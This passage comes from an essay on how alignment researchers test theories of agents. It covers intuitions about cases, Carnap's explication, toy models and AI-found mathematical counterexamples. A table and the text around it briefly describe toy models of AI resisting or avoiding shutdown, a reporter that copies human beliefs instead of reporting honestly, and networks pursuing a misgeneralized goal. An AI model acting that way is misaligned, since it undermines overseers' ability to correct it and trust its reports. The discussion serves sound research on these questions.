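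Altair then explained that by "experiments" he had meant work such as training a network, and that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. He wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years he didn't have one to test, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more years. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how long researchers can safely go without a test. Altair is right that nobody can test a prediction before there is one, but he doesn't say what would convince him that the approach had failed.

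Some theoretical ideas have already led to predictions. Cole Wyeth, commenting on *Agent foundations*, said he had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at imitating an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program and favours the shorter ones. They apparently are, without any special training, though he called the connection very loose. Mateusz Bagiński suggested that a theory of agents might be more like the study of complex systems, where researchers often have to observe and simulate, than like computation. His example was Kleiber's law, under which an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists measured this long before anyone derived it from the way blood vessels and similar networks branch.

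Later posts have continued the dispute. One from November 2025 supports Altair because people can't learn by trial and error from a superintelligence that has escaped their control, so they have to reason things out beforehand. Another compares parts of agent foundations to the work of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who wrote equations about the self and its desires. Its author liked Andrew Critch's idea that agents have boundaries, which Critch illustrated with an employee who can't keep work out of home life. But Critch then formalized a boundary as an approximate Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates a system from its surroundings, and the author worried that this was too precise for such a rough idea.

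A commenter on that post asked why, if these theories apply to any agent, hardly anyone has used them on ChatGPT or Claude. Someone else replied that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and that studying present systems may reveal little because an AI could invent a different kind of AI. That is a good reason not to be reassured when a theory works on present systems, but the theories are still worth testing on them, because a definition meant for every agent is wrong if it is wrong about one we already have.

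### When people judge a case differently

Cases can test a definition only if somebody knows the right answers. In their literature review on goal-directedness, Shimi, Campolo and Collman credit Vanessa Kosoy with suggesting that intuitions are philosophy's equivalent of experimental data. A good definition should agree with intuitions in simple, obvious cases. It may contradict one intuition if it fits most of the others well, just as a physicist might ignore one odd measurement.

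Philosophers call this the method of cases. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Edouard Machery illustrates it with Edmund Gettier's attack on the idea that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose someone looks at a clock at three o'clock and it shows the right time, but only because it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Their belief that it is three is true and justified, so it meets the definition, but most philosophers would say they don't know what time it is, which makes the case a false positive for the definition.

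Machery is one of the method's main critics. *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* reviews many experiments in which people's verdicts depended on their demographic group or on how the experimenters presented the case. A reviewer in the London Review of Books lists differences by country, language, age and gender, and finds the amount of variation disquieting. Machery also objects that philosophers' cases are often strange and separate things that normally go together. Akagi, in *Finding the Bounds of Machery's Critique*, describes Machery's conclusion as scepticism about a whole class of knowledge, including knowledge of what words mean and of what causation or right action is.

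Alignment researchers should take this seriously. In ordinary life, a player who tries to win makes winning more likely, and the Go player example works only because Shin Jinseo is secretly standing behind him. But researchers can't avoid strange cases, because a very capable machine would itself be one. Since the verdicts on the bottle cap and liver examples come mostly from people who read the same few websites, researchers could at least ask more people.

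Some verdicts are more reliable than others. IAI's *When are intuitions a good guide to reality?* notes that Gettier's verdict is widely shared and stable across groups. It recommends asking how much more likely you would be to have an intuition if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a researcher is undecided about whether a rolling ball optimizes, then feels strongly that it doesn't. If they would feel this way 90% of the time when the ball doesn't optimize and 30% of the time when it does, their confidence that it doesn't should rise from 50% to 75%. But they might feel this way 80% of the time even if the ball did optimize, because balls don't look like minds. Their confidence should then rise only to about 53%. If ten colleagues learned the word "optimizer" from the same essay, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions.

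This calculation assumes that there is a fact about whether the ball optimizes. Ash and Clarke-Doane, in *Intuition and Observation*, question the comparison between intuitions and data for a related reason. Scientists largely agree about the observations they need to explain, whereas mathematicians who rely on intuition to choose axioms don't start with the same agreement. Two researchers who disagree about whether the ball optimizes may already agree on everything it does, so they may not be able to settle the question with another measurement, as two physicists could if they got different readings from a thermometer.

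The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed replacing an existing concept with a more exact one and asking whether the replacement is better for our purposes. This method, which he called **explication**, avoids the question of whether a definition captures the existing concept. Carnap wanted the replacement to be similar enough to the old concept to do its job, exact, fruitful (meaning that it helps us state many general laws or theorems), and as simple as the other requirements allow. His example was the word "fish", which once included whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because they could say more that was true of all the animals it covered, and they didn't have to prove that people who called whales fish were misusing the word.

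Altair's decision to count rolling balls as optimizers is an explication in this sense. He doesn't need most people to agree that a rolling ball is an optimizer, because he argues that the broader category will be easier to understand. His argument would fail if the category proved unhelpful, which researchers can find out.

However, usefulness depends on what someone wants to do. The broad category may suit a mathematician who studies attractors, but it is nearly useless to an engineer who wants a warning about dangerous systems. The philosopher P. F. Strawson complained that Carnap's method changes the subject, like giving a physiology textbook to someone who wishes they understood the human heart. An engineer who asks whether a network will resist shutdown and gets a theorem about basins of attraction could fairly make the same complaint.

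Judging whether a definition is useful also takes much longer than judging whether it fits a clear case. It takes a few seconds to decide that a bottle cap isn't an optimizer, but it might take years to learn whether a definition leads to good theorems, and longer to learn whether those theorems help anyone control a machine. Intuitions about clear cases are therefore still useful as an early warning. If a definition contradicts one, its defenders should be able to explain what they gain by accepting the contradiction.

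### What a toy model leaves out

Even when everyone agrees on a definition, a toy model might be too simple to support conclusions about real systems. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) distinguishes two kinds. An **embedded** toy model belongs to a well-confirmed theory. For example, one can calculate the Earth's orbit as if the Sun and the Earth were the only objects. This is false, but we can use Newton's laws to add Jupiter and calculate how much difference it makes. An **autonomous** toy model does not belong to such a theory.

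Their main example of an autonomous model is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two groups of people live at random places on a grid, and anyone moves if fewer than about 30% of their neighbours belong to their own group. Someone with eight neighbours therefore stays if three belong to their group, but moves if only two do. Everyone is willing to be in a minority, yet after a few rounds the grid separates into large single-group areas.

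Schelling's model refutes the claim that segregation must come from strong prejudice, but it doesn't explain why Chicago is segregated. In the model, people know every neighbour's group and can move whenever they like, and income makes no difference. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that the model gives "how-possibly" understanding, meaning that it shows how segregation could happen. Showing how it actually happens would require evidence that the same cause is at work in a real city.

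Making a model more realistic can make it harder to understand. The sociologist Peter Hedström simulated unemployment among young people in Stockholm with 87,924 agents based on real records. His model is much closer to the facts than Schelling's, but Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can grasp how it works as a whole. Simple models can instead serve as a starting point. Two physicists modelled an economy as a gas, with people exchanging money at random when they meet. A later version let people keep some of their money at each meeting and matched income data better.

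The toy models in alignment theory are nearly all autonomous, because nobody has a well-confirmed theory of agents:

| Toy model | What it shows could happen | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The shutdown button | An agent with full compensation for being stopped leaves out a stop control to save a little effort | Whether training would produce an agent that weighs outcomes this way |
| The off-switch game | A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it | Whether anyone can keep a capable system unsure in the right way |
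| The misplaced plus sign | A single programming error removes that reason | How often real designs would contain such an error |
| The guarded vault | A reporter that copies human beliefs does as well in training as an honest one | Which of the two training would find |

Toy models are better at refuting general claims than at supporting them. The shutdown-button model is a counterexample to the claim that compensation is enough to make any agent safe to switch off, however unrealistic the model is. A model in which a safety method works shows only that the method *can* work. To find out what usually happens, researchers need experiments like the one in which trained networks learned to chase keys instead of chests, and even that experiment was limited to a small maze.

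A toy model may not even show that something is possible. Sjölin Wirling, in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, examines the common view that we can trust a toy model about what is possible if the world it describes is credible, like that of a realistic novel. But a story can be coherent and still impossible. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, police arrest people for crimes that psychics have foreseen. The story's coherence is no evidence that anyone could see the future. We reject that idea because of what we know about physics, and our judgement of a toy model is likewise limited by what we already know.

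Christiano's example of an AI that simulates every atom seemed coherent until someone considered how much information a computer can store about a world that includes the computer.

Sjölin Wirling adds that there are several kinds of possibility, and that philosophers who defend the common view need to say which kind toy models reveal. An agent in a toy model is mathematically possible if its definition contains no contradiction, which is usually easy to check. People who worry about AI have a narrower question, whether training a network could produce such an agent. The mathematics of the shutdown button can't settle that, because the model doesn't include training.

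### Counterexamples found by machine

AI systems have recently made one kind of test much easier. The Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had tried to settle since 1939, concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into a new list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. If such a map scales small volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, it can be reversed within any small enough region. The conjecture was that any map like this can also be reversed as a whole.

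In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three numbers, which came from work by the AI system Claude Fable. The map sends three different points to the same place. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the formulas, and the shortest turns (a, b, c) into

2a − 3a²b − a³c

The three points are (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). At the second point the formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and the other two points, which are just as easy to check, also give 0. Checking the other two formulas takes only a few more minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the result by computer on the day of the announcement. Finding the counterexample was harder. About 1,300 terms have to vanish for the stretching factor to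 be constant, so Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. The conjecture is still open for two variables.

This was one of many such results. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) reports more than 15 counterexamples that its author found with GPT Pro in a year, and lists ten notable conjectures that AI reportedly disproved in 2026. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes a method in which a language model guesses a counterexample, looking especially at extreme and borderline cases, and then writes a formal proof that a computer can check. Such a tool would have helped the people who believed the resampling theorem, because the theorem's worst cases were too extreme for an ordinary numerical search to find.

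Computers are less useful for deciding whether a definition fits a concept than for checking a counterexample to a theorem. A counterexample to a definition is a case that the definition gets wrong. A computer can calculate that a bottle cap counts as an optimizer under some formula, but a person has to decide whether that is a mistake. A language model could give an opinion, but it learned the word "optimizer" from what people have written, so its opinion would be weak independent evidence.

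Even in mathematics, it matters whether a counterexample refutes an idea or only its wording. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tested language models on randomly chosen conjectures, noted that the models sometimes claimed only to refute a conjecture "exactly as stated". They often then listed small changes to the conjecture that would rule out the counterexample. Somebody then has to decide whether the original idea was wrong or just badly worded, which is what Lakatos's pupils argued about.

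A counterexample may also leave people wondering why the conjecture failed. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) argues that we want understanding from mathematics as well as true statements. Tao wrote his explanation of the Jacobian counterexample for this reason. He traces the three points to the three ways of splitting a product of three different factors into one factor and a pair. He still has no fully satisfying explanation of why another step works.

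A researcher could also save some time in testing definitions by having a language model invent a thousand cases, calculating what several rival definitions imply about each, and asking people to judge only the few dozen where those implications differ. But this would miss any case that all the definitions get wrong in the same way. The Go player was such a case for every definition that compares what happens with and without him.
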